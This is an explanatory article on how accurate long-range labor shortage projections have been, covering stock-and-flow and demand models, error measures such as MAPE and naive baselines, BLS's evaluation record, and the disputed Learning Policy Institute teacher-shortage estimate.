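# How accurate long-range labor shortage projections have been, and what the record implies for AI forecasts

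## What a shortage projection claims and how it is calculated

A labor shortage projection estimates how far demand for workers in an occupation will exceed supply in some future year. Governments and professional bodies have published such projections for decades, most often for doctors, nurses, engineers and teachers. Some have changed from a shortage to a surplus. In 2004 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the US agency that models the health workforce, projected that the country would be short more than 1 million full-time-equivalent registered nurses by 2020. A later set of HRSA projections showed a surplus of 340,000 registered nurses by 2025, according to *Nursing Projections Methodology*, a note from Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce.

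People keep making these projections because training is slow. A new medical school takes five to ten years to build, and a US doctor spends roughly ten to fifteen years in college, medical school and residency, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Why Health Workforce Projections Are Worth Doing*. If planners wait until patients cannot find a doctor, newly trained doctors will arrive too late. The horizon, the number of years between making a projection and its target year, therefore tends to be long. *Methods for health workforce projection model* (Lee, Crettenden and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies published since 2010 and found a median horizon of 15 years.

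### Supply, demand and need

Supply is the number of workers, or hours of work, available in an occupation in a given year. Since many people work part time, modelers usually state it in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count a part-time worker as a fraction of a full-time one. The method of conversion can change between editions. In its 2004 model, HRSA counted every part-time nurse as half an FTE. It now divides a worker's weekly hours by 40, so a part-time nurse who works 30 hours a week counts as 0.75 of an FTE instead of 0.5.

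Demand is the number of workers that employers or patients would pay for at going wages and prices. Need is the number of workers judged necessary to reach a chosen standard of service, whether or not anyone will pay for them. A poor town can need more dentists even though its existing dentist has too few patients. Of the 40 studies in the review by Lee and colleagues, 25 used a need-based method and 10 started from the services people already use, which is closer to demand. Newspapers call the result a shortage in both cases, though only the need figure depends heavily on someone's choice of standard.

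The projected gap is projected demand or need minus projected supply in the target year. A positive gap is a shortage, and a negative gap is a surplus.

Modelers insist on distinguishing a projection, which describes what follows if stated assumptions hold, from a prediction, which describes what will happen. George Zangaro, who directed HRSA's workforce analysis center, advised in his slides on the agency's 2012–2025 nursing figures that people put less weight on the supply and demand numbers and more on the factors behind them (Zangaro, 2015). The distinction also matters because people react to projections. Students avoid a profession projected to have a surplus, and legislators fund one projected to have a shortage. Charting Nursing's Future (2017) credited the researcher Peter Buerhaus's forecast of a shortage of half a million nurses by 2020 with setting off the recruitment drives that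 averted the crisis.

Both points are fair, but together they make a projection very hard to fault, because no set of assumptions holds exactly and any miss can be explained as a warning that worked. A legislature that pays for new medical schools because of a projected shortage is in practice treating the projection as a prediction, so it's reasonable to judge the projection as one.

### The formulas

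Nearly all forecasters project supply with a stock-and-flow model, which starts from today's workforce and adds entrants and subtracts leavers year by year. All 40 studies in the 2024 review used one.

Supply next year = supply this year + entrants − leavers

Leavers = leaving rate × supply this year

FTE supply = supply × share working in the occupation × average weekly hours ÷ 40

The modeler runs the first two lines once for each year of the projection, starting from the previous year's result. They usually do this separately for each age group, because a 62-year-old is much more likely to leave than a 32-year-old.

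HRSA's 2004 nursing model, for example, began with the roughly 2.7 million people who held a registered nurse's license in 2000. Each year it added new graduates (about 71,100 in 2000, and fairly steady after that) and a net 3,500 nurses from abroad, and it subtracted those who died, retired or let their license lapse. It then applied the share of each age and education group that actually worked in nursing. The model projected the same number of licensed nurses in 2020 as in 2000, but a 4 percent drop in full-time-equivalent supply, from 1.89 million to 1.81 million, because the workforce would be older and participation differs by age.

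Demand takes a different formula, with one term for each age group:

Demand = sum over age groups of (people in the group × services used per person × workers per unit of service)

HRSA split the population into 32 groups by age, sex and whether they lived in a metropolitan area, and estimated how many hospital days, clinic visits and other services each group would use. It then multiplied those amounts by the number of nurses needed per unit of service. For inpatient care in short-term hospitals, HRSA projected that demand for nurses would rise 36 percent between 2000 and 2020, from 874,700 to 1,187,000. Dividing these totals by HRSA's staffing ratios implies that hospital days grow about 15 percent. The ratios themselves rise 18 percent, from 6.5 to 7.7 nurses per 1,000 days. So an assumption about workload accounts for more than half of the projected growth in this setting, a larger share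 than the aging population, which usually gets the most attention.

That model was unusually elaborate. Simpler ones hold the use rates and the workload constant, so only the population changes, and most hold wages constant too. Even HRSA kept staffing ratios fixed in school health, public health and a few other settings, and in its baseline it assumed that registered nurses' pay would grow at the same rate as that of licensed practical nurses, who earn less.

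Assuming that use rates will stay constant is itself a prediction. HRSA's *HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement* (2025), which covers the agency's current Health Workforce Simulation Model, gives the example of GLP-1 drugs for obesity. If they sharply cut diabetes and heart disease, past use rates will overstate demand for everyone who treats those conditions.

### Why a small change in supply moves the gap so much

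A simple example starts with 100,000 workers and demand for 100,000. Each year 4,000 people enter the workforce and 3 percent of it leaves, while demand grows 2 percent. In the first year the workforce gains 4,000 and loses 3,000, so supply is 101,000 and demand is 102,000. After ten years supply is about 108,800 and demand is about 121,900, so the projected gap is about 13,100 workers.

If 5,000 people enter each year instead, supply after ten years is about 117,500, only 8 percent higher than before, but the gap shrinks by two thirds, to about 4,400. About 5,500 entrants a year would close it. The gap is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small percentage change in either one changes the gap by a large percentage.

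| What changes | Supply in year 10 | Demand in year 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 108,800 | 121,900 | 13,100 |
| 5,000 entrants a year, not 4,000 | 117,500 | 121,900 | 4,400 |
| 2.5 percent leave each year, not 3 | 113,400 | 121,900 | 8,500 |
| Demand grows 1.5 percent a year, not 2 | 108,800 | 116,100 | 7,300 |
| Demand starts 5 percent above supply | 108,800 | 128,000 | 19,200 |

Nobody knows a leaving rate or a demand growth rate ten years out to within half a percentage point, and lowering either rate by that much cuts this shortage by more than a third. Extending the original case to twenty years increases the gap to about 33,400.

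The last row of the table involves no forecasting. Few occupations have a good direct measure of current demand, so modelers have often set demand equal to supply in the starting year. "Supply equals demand at baseline" is the first assumption on Zangaro's list for the 2012–2025 nursing projections. A model built this way can only measure how the gap between supply and demand changes after the starting year, and it leaves out any shortage or surplus that already existed. HRSA began changing this in 2025 and now uses hospital and academic vacancy data to estimate the shortage of nurses in the starting year.

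HRSA's current nursing projections show the same sensitivity. *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025) projects a supply of 3,509,970 full-time equivalent registered nurses in 2038 and a demand for 3,618,930, which leaves a shortage of 108,960. A supply 3.1 percent higher would erase that shortage. An earlier HRSA edition projected a shortage of 337,970 for 2036. The newer edition projects 204,690 for 2033 and 108,960 for 2038, so the projected shortage for roughly the same period has shrunk by about half between editions.

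Two teams can disagree even about whether there will be a shortage or a surplus. Georgetown CEW estimated 2020 demand for registered and practical nurses together at 4.14 million, and HRSA's figures, which the center adjusted to the same year, came to 4.13 million. Yet the center found a shortage of 192,620 nurses, while HRSA's numbers implied a surplus of 248,660. The two results differed by about 11 percent of the workforce, almost entirely because the supply estimates differed.

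### A shortage at what wage?

Economists tend to think about shortages in terms of pay. In *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013) define an occupational shortage as a lasting state in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions, in a particular place and time. The wage matters because when it rises, more people want the job and employers want fewer workers.

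In a textbook example from OpenStax's *Demand and Supply at Work in Labor Markets*, employers around Minneapolis would hire 47,000 nurses at a salary of $75,000, but only 34,000 nurses would take the work, a shortage of 13,000. At $85,000, employers would hire 41,000 nurses and the same number would take the work. At $90,000, there is a surplus of 5,000 nurses. The salary is the only difference between the three cases, which have the same population, illnesses and nursing schools.

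Most long-range projections have no such mechanism. In its 2004 work, HRSA ran its supply and demand models independently, and acknowledged that a growing shortage would push up nurses' wages, which would draw in more nurses and dampen demand. The agency's current model still lacks a link from a shortage to wages. In 2004, HRSA did test the effects of higher pay on supply and demand separately. If registered nurses' pay rose 1 percent a year faster than pay in competing occupations, or 22 percent over twenty years, HRSA estimated that supply in 2020 would be 228,000 FTEs above the baseline. If their pay rose that much faster than practical nurses' pay, it estimated that demand would be 285,000 FTEs lower. Together, these two effects would cut the projected shortage by about half, from about 1,017,000 to about 504,000. These are rough figures because HRSA had little evidence on how strongly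 nurses respond to pay. One study it cited had estimates ranging from 0.18 to 2.82 percent more work for each 1 percent rise in wages.

Shortages can have causes other than employers refusing to raise pay. Barnow and colleagues point out that training takes years, that licensing limits entry, and that in health care a third party such as a government insurer often sets the rate of pay. When the rate is low, the supply of workers can match the demand from employers and still provide less care than society would like. Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, who also described shortages in which demand keeps rising faster than supply can respond, called this a "social demand shortage". This is a claim about need, and it is reasonable as long as whoever makes it states what standard of service they have in mind and who should pay for it.

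The economic definition is also hard to apply to the present, let alone to 2040. Some vacancies exist in any healthy market, and there is no clear line between a tight market and one with a shortage. Barnow and colleagues examined four occupations with a reputation for shortages, including pharmacists and home care workers, and found no current shortage in any of them, though their study took place during a severe recession. Pharmacists had been scarce a few years earlier, when grocery stores were opening pharmacy counters. Then wages went up, positions became hard to fill, and demand for pharmacists declined.

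### Why the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects no overall shortage

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year employment projections every year. People who argue that a country is about to run out of workers often cite them, but BLS does not project an overall shortage or surplus, and its method could not produce one.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first projects the labor force and feeds it into a model of the whole economy. It then projects each industry's output, the jobs needed to produce that output, and the mix of occupations that fills those jobs. It also assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the target year. BLS explains in the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026) that employment in the target year therefore roughly equals the labor force minus frictional unemployment, meaning people who are between jobs. If the projected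 labor force goes up, projected employment goes up with it.

BLS projects total employment to grow 3.5 percent from 2025 to 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, after 10.9 percent growth in the previous decade. The slowdown alone is not evidence that employers will want fewer people, because slower labor force growth would produce the same result. The figures for single occupations don't measure shortages either. BLS projects that nurse practitioner jobs will grow 41 percent, but it does not separately project how many nurse practitioners there will be to fill them.

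The usual mistake is to treat the difference between the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) projections of total jobs and the labor force as a shortage. One total counts jobs and the other counts people, some people hold two jobs, and the totals come from different surveys. For 2012, BLS had projected 165.3 million jobs and a labor force of 162.3 million. Horrigan (2004), in *Employment projections to 2012*, complained that analysts had long treated such differences as a shortage, in this case of 3 million workers. More than twenty years later, the BLS *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* still includes the same warning.

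Full employment is probably a sensible assumption for the economy as a whole over ten years. Horrigan lists the ways firms adjust when workers are scarce, including overtime, new technology, reorganized work, immigration and hiring abroad. But because BLS figures assume full employment, they can't support or refute a claim that the country will run short of workers, which is what many readers want to learn from them. Even without an overall shortage, there may be too few nurses in one state and too many in another.

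### Microsimulation and system dynamics

Microsimulation, which HRSA's current model uses, replaces the groups in a stock-and-flow model with individuals. HRSA builds a file of records representing real health workers, so one survey respondent who represents 100 nurses becomes 100 identical records. In each simulated year, every worker has a probability of retiring, moving to another state or changing careers that depends on age, sex and other traits. New graduates join the file, and an equation predicts each worker's weekly hours. On the demand side, simulated patients use care according to their age, health and insurance. The method allows much finer detail, down to single states, but the projections still depend on assumptions. HRSA's main scenario assumes that recent graduate numbers and retirement patterns will continue. HRSA also publishes alternatives with 10 percent more or fewer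 graduates, or with retirement two years earlier or later, and these are often more informative than the headline figure.

System dynamics adds feedback to the stocks and flows. Each can depend on the others, with delays, so a shortage can change the flow of entrants several years later. In one US physician model that Lee and colleagues describe, supply responds to demand. For example, immigration may slow when the supply of doctors exceeds demand. This approach is closer to how labor markets behave and partly answers the economists' objection about wages, but the modeler must estimate the size of every response, and the data are often missing. Of the 40 studies in the review, 7 used system dynamics. Only 8 of the 40 tested their model's figures against historical data.

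## How to score a projection once its target year has passed

Few modelers check their figures against historical data, so anyone who wants to know how an old projection turned out will usually have to score it themselves. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to find an actual figure that measures the same thing as the projected one, and to work out how good a score anyone could have expected.

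### Fix the claim and find a matching actual figure

The first step is to record what the forecaster projected: the occupation, place, target year, unit and number. These should come from the original document, because press reports tend to drop the unit, and a teacher forecast in headcount can differ a lot from one in full-time equivalents. If the forecaster published several scenarios, the score should use the one they presented as the main one, because it is nearly always possible to find a scenario afterwards that came close. BLS publishes its employment projections only for the final year and only for the nation as a whole, so it isn't fair to check one halfway through the decade or against a single state.

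The next step is to find the actual value under the same definition the projection used. This can take more work than all the other steps combined. A BLS survey counted 8,321,000 managers in 1998 and 5,893,000 in 2006. Wyatt (2010), in *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, thought the most likely reason for the drop was a new occupational classification that defined managers more narrowly. BLS had projected too many jobs for seven of the nine managerial occupations in his comparison. The average error for the nine was 67 percent, compared with 31 percent for all occupations. Much of that 67 percent probably reflects the new definition.

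An evaluator can drop the occupations that no longer match or convert the old codes into new ones. Wyatt could compare only about half of the occupations BLS had projected. According to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, the agency kept only exact matches when it scored the 2012–22 projections, then converted the codes for 2014–24 to include every occupation. Dropping occupations probably makes projections look more accurate than they were, since statisticians are most likely to redefine the occupations that are changing fastest.

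Statisticians also revise the starting figures. The 2000 census found 6.8 million more people than the Census Bureau had projected a year earlier, so the population estimates behind the 1996 projections were probably too low from the start. In such cases it's usually better to compare growth rates than levels.

### Measure the size of the error and its direction

Percent error = (projected − actual) ÷ actual × 100

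Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) = average of the percent errors, ignoring plus and minus signs

Average signed error = average of the percent errors, keeping the signs

MAPE measures how far off the projections were. The average signed error measures bias, meaning a tendency to project too high (positive) or too low (negative). Four of the sixteen sectors in BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 make a small example, with employment in thousands:

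| Sector | Projected for 2024 | Actual in 2024 | Percent error | Percent error of a trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 21,852 | 22,527 | −3.0 | −3.6 |
| Retail trade | 16,129 | 15,532 | +3.8 | −6.1 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 4,777 | 6,655 | −28.2 | −30.7 |
| Mining | 924 | 586 | +57.7 | +92.5 |

BLS projected 1.6 million too few jobs in the four sectors together, but the average signed error of its four projections is +7.6 percent because a simple average gives mining, with 586,000 workers, the same weight as health care, with 22.5 million. Weighting each sector by its actual employment changes the average signed error to −3.6 percent and cuts the MAPE from 23.2 to 7.7 percent. The weighted measures suit someone who cares about the total number of workers, and the unweighted ones suit a student choosing among occupations.

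Weighted and unweighted MAPEs can differ greatly. Two outside researchers, Stekler and Thomas (2005, *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*), scored the projections that BLS made in 1989 for the year 2000. They found an unweighted MAPE of 45.2 percent across 338 occupations and a weighted one of 15.0 percent. They also warn against judging a forecaster on the error in a single target year, which might fall in a recession. The remedy is to score several projections by the same forecaster.

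Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) doesn't work for a shortage. If a forecaster projects a shortage of 13,000 workers in an occupation of about 110,000, and the true shortage is 1,000, the error is 1,200 percent. It would be infinite if the true shortage were zero. Dividing the miss by the size of the workforce is more sensible, and gives about 11 percent.

### Compare the error with a naive baseline

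Whether a 15 percent error is good depends on how well someone could have done using a simple rule instead of a model. This rule, called a naive baseline, must use only information that was available when the forecaster made the projection.

Wyatt tried four such rules on the 1996–2006 projections. The crudest kept every occupation at its 1996 share of total employment and let the total grow at the rate BLS had projected, 14 percent. Its weighted MAPE was 16.4 percent, slightly worse than BLS's 15.3 percent. A rule that continued each occupation's 1986–96 growth did worse still, at 21.2 percent. The constant-share rule predicted the direction of change correctly more often than BLS did. It projected growth in every occupation, which was right for 67.7 percent of them, while BLS was right for 66.2 percent.

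A high score for predicting the direction of employment change may only mean that most occupations grew. Beating a trend line can also be easy. The one BLS used as its baseline for industries in 2014–24 was based on the years 2004 to 2014, which included the housing crash. It put construction employment in 2024 at 3.5 million, while BLS projected 6.9 million and the actual figure was 8.2 million.

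### Separate the model's errors from its assumptions

A projection can miss because the model was poor or because its assumptions about outside events, such as a recession or a new law, were wrong. An evaluator can find out which by rerunning the model with the actual value of one input.

The simple occupation in the previous section had a projected supply of 108,800 after ten years. Suppose the actual supply turns out to be 122,400, because 5,000 people entered each year instead of 4,000 and 2.5 percent left instead of 3. Running the model again with 5,000 entrants and the original leaving rate gives 117,500. The assumption about entrants therefore accounts for about 8,700 of the 13,600 workers the projection missed, and the leaving rate accounts for the other 4,900. If a legislature paid for the extra entrants because the projection alarmed it, the forecaster is less to blame for the error,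 since the projection itself changed the outcome.

This test can also show that a projection was right by luck. In 1989 BLS projected a labor force of 141.1 million for 2000, and the actual figure was 140.9 million. Stekler and Thomas reran the calculation with the actual population and got 144.7 million, 3.8 million too many. The Census Bureau had underestimated the population, BLS had overestimated the share of people who would work, and the errors canceled. Stekler and Thomas argue that evaluators should neither penalize forecasters for errors in figures they took from elsewhere nor credit them when those errors hide their own.

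Errors sometimes offset each other partly by design. In an evaluation of its projections to 2006, 2008 and 2010, BLS (2015) explained that it had raised its participation rates slightly because it expected the Census Bureau's population figures to be too low, and it preferred an error in the rates to an error in the labor force total. The adjustment was small, though. For 2006, Wyatt estimated it at 0.1 or 0.2 percent, while BLS's participation rate was 1.4 percentage points too high.

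Forecasters often blame a recession for their errors, which is usually fair because nobody can predict ten years ahead when a recession will come. But forecasters choose some of their assumptions about the economy. For 2010, BLS assumed an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, about the lowest of the previous boom, while other government agencies assumed between 4.5 and 5.2 percent. BLS later concluded that 4.0 percent was probably too low to last, and it adopted a more formal full-employment assumption starting with its 2002–12 projections.

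### Why the shortage itself can rarely be scored

Supply is easy enough to count afterwards from license registers and surveys, but demand is harder because surveys record the people employers hired and miss those they would have hired if they could. Employment roughly equals supply in a shortage and demand in a surplus, when the remaining workers are unemployed or doing something else.

Suppose a forecaster projected a supply of 109,000 people, a demand of 122,000 and a shortage of 13,000, and employment in the target year is 109,000. The projection may have been exactly right, or employers may have wanted only 109,000 people and there was no shortage. Employment is the same in both cases, so neither the employment count nor a perfect score on supply can show whether the shortage occurred.

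The evaluator has to use indirect evidence. The most obvious kind is vacancies, which can be compared with the vacancy rate that the projected shortage implies. If the shortage of just over 1 million nurses that HRSA projected for 2020 had fully occurred, more than one in three nursing positions would have been empty, and hospital surveys would have shown it. Vacancy data can therefore rule out a very large shortage, but they are much less useful for a small one, because normal turnover always leaves some positions open. Positions that stay open for many months are better evidence of a small shortage. Vacancies are also poor evidence of a shortage relative to need, because employers don't advertise jobs that nobody will pay for.

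Pay is probably the best evidence of a shortage where employers compete for workers. If an occupation is short of people, its pay should rise faster than pay in occupations with similar training, as it did for pharmacists when stores were opening pharmacy counters. Where a government or insurer sets the rates, flat pay is weak evidence against a shortage. A rise in pay may also end a shortage before the target year, in which case the forecaster was right that a shortage was developing but wrong that it would last.

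Unemployment is more useful for detecting a surplus than a shortage, but it can miss a surplus too, because trained people who can't find work in their field usually take another job. It therefore helps to check how many recent graduates work outside the field. Waiting times come closest to measuring unmet need, especially in health care, where prices often don't adjust. But patients also wait because a hospital lacks beds or scanners.

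When several of these measures agree, they show whether there was a shortage and roughly how severe it was, but none of them gives its size. An evaluator can therefore calculate the percentage error in the supply projection but has to rely on judgment to assess the projected shortage.

### What the Bureau of Labor Statistics' record shows

BLS has the fullest record available because it projects employment, which it can count later, and has published evaluations of its own projections for decades. This record provides little direct evidence about shortages. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 is the latest, and the table compares it with four earlier evaluations.

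| Period | Projected growth (%) | Actual growth (%) | Direction right (%) | Share error, BLS | Share error, baseline | Occupations where BLS was closer | Occupations where baseline was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–14 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 82 | 13.6 | 15.6 | 439 | 320 |
| 2006–16 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 78 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 461 | 298 |
| 2008–18 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 78 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 413 | 324 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 77 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 432 | 316 |
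| 2014–24 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 86 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 475 | 345 |

BLS skipped 2010–20 because of the pandemic's effect on the 2020 data. The direction figures count single occupations up to 2008–18 and occupational groups after that, so the 86 percent is not comparable with the 78 percent. The 86 percent is also less impressive because 18 of the 22 major groups grew between 2014 and 2024, so predicting growth for every group would have been right 82 percent of the time.

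The first three growth projections were too high, by 9.6, 6.8 and 3.4 percentage points, and the next two were too low, by 2.4 and 6.4. Because these errors partly cancel, the average signed error is only 2.2 points, while the average absolute error is 5.7. The five rounds provide less evidence than five independent tests would, because their periods overlap and one recession affected several of them. BLS attributes both the 2004–14 and 2006–16 misses to the 2007–2009 recession. It made the 2008–18 projections while employment was still falling, and notes that the recovery then took unusually long.

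The later misses are harder to excuse. BLS attributes the 2012–22 miss to faster labor force growth and lower unemployment in 2022 than it had projected. For 2014–24 it cites the recovery from the Great Recession and the expansion after the pandemic. That explanation seems incomplete, because BLS's method assumes full employment in the target year, so the projection for 2024 should already have included a full recovery.

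The share error measures how well BLS projected the mix of jobs, regardless of any error in total employment. BLS adds up the absolute differences between each occupation's projected and actual shares of employment. Half of that sum, the dissimilarity index, is the percentage of jobs that would have to move to another occupation for the projected mix to match the actual one. For 2014–24, the index is 9.8 percent for BLS and about 10.6 percent for the baseline.

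The baseline assumes that each occupation's share of jobs stays the same, so its error is the amount by which the mix of jobs changed. BLS's error was smaller in all five periods, by 13 percent in 2004–14, 8 percent in 2006–16, 7 percent in 2008–18, 4 percent in 2012–22 and 7 percent in 2014–24. BLS still failed to predict the great majority of the change in the mix. It was closer than the baseline for 56 to 61 percent of occupations, where a coin toss would give 50. BLS beat the baseline by the most in 2004–14, when its growth projection was worst, so a bad projection of total growth doesn't imply a bad projection of the mix.

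BLS's record is uneven for the professions that most often appear in shortage projections. Its projections were more accurate than the baseline in all five rounds for healthcare practitioners, including doctors and nurses, and for architects and engineers. In 2014–24 its error for healthcare practitioners was 0.04 percentage points of total employment, compared with 0.55 for the baseline. The baseline was narrowly more accurate in three of the five rounds for the education group, which includes teachers. It was also more accurate in the last three rounds for healthcare support workers, such as aides.

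Older evaluations reached similar conclusions. Stekler and Thomas found that BLS's projections for 2000 were in most cases about as accurate as simple extrapolation, although they were much better for the major occupational groups. Only 6 of the 20 occupations that BLS expected to grow fastest did so. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, reviewed fifty years of changing procedures and found that BLS had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate. For labor supply, BLS's *Labor Force Projections*, which summarizes four rounds of projections ending between 2012 and 2018, reports that BLS's projections and naive ones were about equally accurate and that both consistently overestimated labor force growth.

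### Right direction, too little change

BLS's most persistent fault may be projecting too little change. Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*, judged those projections "too conservative" but correct about most general trends. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, similarly found that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has understated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. His most striking case is data scientists, whose numbers grew 553 percent when BLS had projected 23 percent. That figure needs care because data scientists had no code of their own until the 2018 revision of the occupational classification, and growth from a small base produces large percentages.

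A good forecaster should show some of this caution. Much of the change in any occupation is unpredictable, and a forecaster who can't tell which occupations will surge or collapse does best by keeping projections close to the average. In *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia analysis, Atalay (2020) found that BLS's projections captured 25.6 percent of the variation in occupations' growth between 2010 and 2019 and 16.3 percent in the 2000s. If a forecaster can foresee only that much and makes the best use of it, actual growth rates will be spread about 2 to 2.5 times as widely as the projected ones. That is close to Heppner's factor, so his finding doesn't by itself show that BLS could have done better with bolder projections.

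Projections sometimes get the direction of change wrong as well, most often where technology is involved. In 2010 BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow 7 percent over the decade, but Atalay reports that it fell by almost half. Heppner adds that retail sales jobs, which BLS expected to hold steady, declined after 2014. BLS has also overestimated how much technology would hold back employment. It expected computerized office equipment to limit growth in several large clerical occupations, but Veneri found that they grew faster than projected. Many occupations also didn't see the increases in automation that BLS had assumed in its projections for 2000.

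Heppner recommends that BLS publish ranges instead of single numbers. Until it does, readers can make a rough range from past errors. For both 2000 and 2006, evaluators found a weighted MAPE of about 15 percent for single occupations, which is larger than most of the shortages forecasters project.

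## Check what is being counted: teacher forecasts

*A Coming Crisis in Teaching?*, published by the Learning Policy Institute (LPI) in September 2016, estimated that US public schools could be short 112,000 teachers a year by 2018. LPI is a California think tank led by the education professor Linda Darling-Hammond. Newspapers were still citing the figure a year later. A projected gap is meaningful only if supply and demand count the same kind of worker over the same period. Critics said LPI's estimate didn't do this, but they were partly wrong, and some of them made mismatched comparisons themselves.

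### How LPI arrived at 112,000

The figure concerns hires in a single year, not the whole workforce. Public schools employed about 3.1 million full-time-equivalent teachers in 2015–16, and most of them stayed on the next year. LPI therefore compared the posts that schools must fill each year with the people available to fill them. Sutcher, Darling-Hammond and Carver-Thomas (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Shortages*, set out the method in full:

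Demand for new hires = change in the total number of teachers + teachers who left

Supply of new hires = newly trained teachers × share who enter teaching + former teachers who return

To estimate the change in the total number of teachers, they used projections from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency that counts pupils and teachers. In these projections, enrollment would grow from 50 million to 53 million by 2025, and the number of pupils per teacher would fall from 16 to 15.3, its level before the 2008 recession. To estimate how many teachers would leave, they relied mainly on a survey in which 7.68 percent of teachers, or about 238,000, had stopped teaching a year later. They applied a separate leaving rate to each level of experience, added a year of experience to the remaining teachers, and repeated the calculation to 2025.

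On the supply side, the number of people completing teacher training had dropped 23 percent between 2009 and 2014. Sutcher and colleagues assumed that 75 to 90 percent of them would enter teaching, and that 28 to 32.3 percent of those who leave teaching come back within five years. From 2016 on, they held the numbers of new and returning teachers constant. The yearly figures, at the midpoint of the supply range, are available in the Economic Policy Institute's *Teacher shortage as estimated by Sutcher, Darling-Hammond, and Carver-Thomas*:

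| School year | Hires demanded | Hires available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 172,800 | 241,800 | −69,000 |
| 2015–16 | 259,800 | 196,100 | 63,700 |
| 2016–17 | 260,500 | 187,500 | 73,000 |
| 2017–18 | 299,800 | 187,600 | 112,200 |
| 2024–25 | 316,000 | 114,900 | 201,100 |

The surplus in 2011–12 is realistic, because districts were laying teachers off. The gap grows by 39,000 between 2016–17 and 2017–18, entirely because demand rises. The last row gives a 2025 supply of 115,000, but LPI's brief gives about 200,000, so the projected shortage for that year is either 201,000 or 116,000, depending on which LPI figure one uses.

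### The dispute over supply and demand

Chad Aldeman of the education consultancy Bellwether argued in *There's A Huge Flaw in the 'Teacher Shortage' Data* (Education Next, 2016) that LPI had compared all hires with new graduates. Many hires are former teachers or people who trained years earlier. Of the about 236,000 teachers schools hired in 2004, only 74,500 had just graduated. The same comparison would produce an apparent shortage in almost any year.

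The Learning Policy Institute (LPI) hadn't done that. Its reply, *Teacher Supply and Demand*, pointed out that its supply line included returning teachers and people who enter teaching up to four years after training. Aldeman had estimated the numbers by eye from a chart. He amended his article and argued instead, in Bellwether's *Teacher Shortage?* (2016), that LPI counts as supply only the people schools are likely to hire. Suppose a college trains 100 teachers, and the local district hires 10 of them and 5 from earlier years. Aldeman argued that LPI would put the supply at 15, even if the college had trained 1,000.

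LPI's method instead multiplies the number of people completing training by an entry rate, so 100 graduates add 75 to 90 people to supply and 1,000 add ten times as many. But Aldeman is right on the narrower point that the entry rate depends on how many jobs there were, because it is based on what graduates actually did. The 75 percent figure describes people who finished college in 2008, just before the layoffs. A graduate who applied for teaching jobs and got none counts the same as one who preferred another career. Sutcher and colleagues recognized the problem and treated 75 percent as a lower bound.

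Counting every graduate as willing to teach would add about 24,000 new entrants to LPI's 2016 midpoint of 113,000, far too few to close the projected gap. The larger unknown is how many people who trained in earlier years but never found a teaching job would still take one.

LPI also had to explain why schools hire so few of the people who train. About 233,000 people completed teacher training in 2009. LPI assumed that 10 percent would not get a license, leaving 210,000, and that 75 percent of those would teach within four years, leaving 157,500. If two thirds of that group start teaching at once, that makes 105,000 new graduates, not far from the 92,500 that NCES recorded for 2008.

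Other critics disputed the demand projection, but they compared a change in the total workforce with an annual shortage. The economist Dan Goldhaber and his coauthor Roddy Theobald argued that if schools kept 16 pupils per teacher instead of moving to 15.5, they would need 100,000 fewer teachers, and the shortage projected for 2021 would essentially vanish. The National Council on Teacher Quality, a research and advocacy group, made much the same argument in *The Ghost of Teacher Shortages Past* (2016). As the Learning Policy Institute correctly replied, the 100,000 builds up over about eight years, or roughly 12,500 hires a year, while the projected shortage is for a single year.

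The assumed leaving rate matters much more. LPI estimated that a rate of 6 percent instead of 8 would have cut demand in 2015–16 by about 63,000 hires, which is the entire shortage it estimated for that year.

### What happened by 2018

A demand for 300,000 hires in 2017–18 implied that schools would add about 46,000 teachers, since they would need only about 254,000 replacements if 8 percent of their 3.17 million teachers left. According to NCES's *Public and private elementary and secondary teachers, enrollment, pupil/teacher ratios* (2022), schools added about 1,000 teachers, going from 3,169,000 in fall 2016 to 3,170,000 in fall 2017, and the number of pupils per teacher stayed at 16.0.

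A newer edition of the federal projections would have given some warning. NCES's 2013 edition of the table projected that schools would add 44,000 teachers between those two years. The 2015 edition, which NCES prepared seven months before the LPI report came out, projected 6,000. Sutcher and colleagues cite a 2014 NCES report for their teacher projections.

Public schools hired 229,000 teachers in fall 2017. LPI had projected demand of 300,000, while NCES had projected 247,000 hires in the 2015 edition. Actual hiring was 71,000 below LPI's projected demand and 41,000 above its projected supply, and together these make up the 112,000 gap it projected. Schools either left the 71,000 posts empty or never created them, and probably most were never created, since the workforce didn't grow. The 41,000 could be underqualified people, whom the hiring count includes, or qualified people whom LPI's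 model missed. The count is also uncertain. NCES reported 218,000 hires for fall 2015 in its 2018 edition and revised the figure to 192,000 in the 2022 edition.

LPI nevertheless considers its projection roughly correct. Sutcher and colleagues found that 36 states reported a total of at least 87,000 teachers without full certification for their jobs in 2016 or 2017. Scaled up to the whole country, the total is about 109,000, which they describe as very close to their projection.

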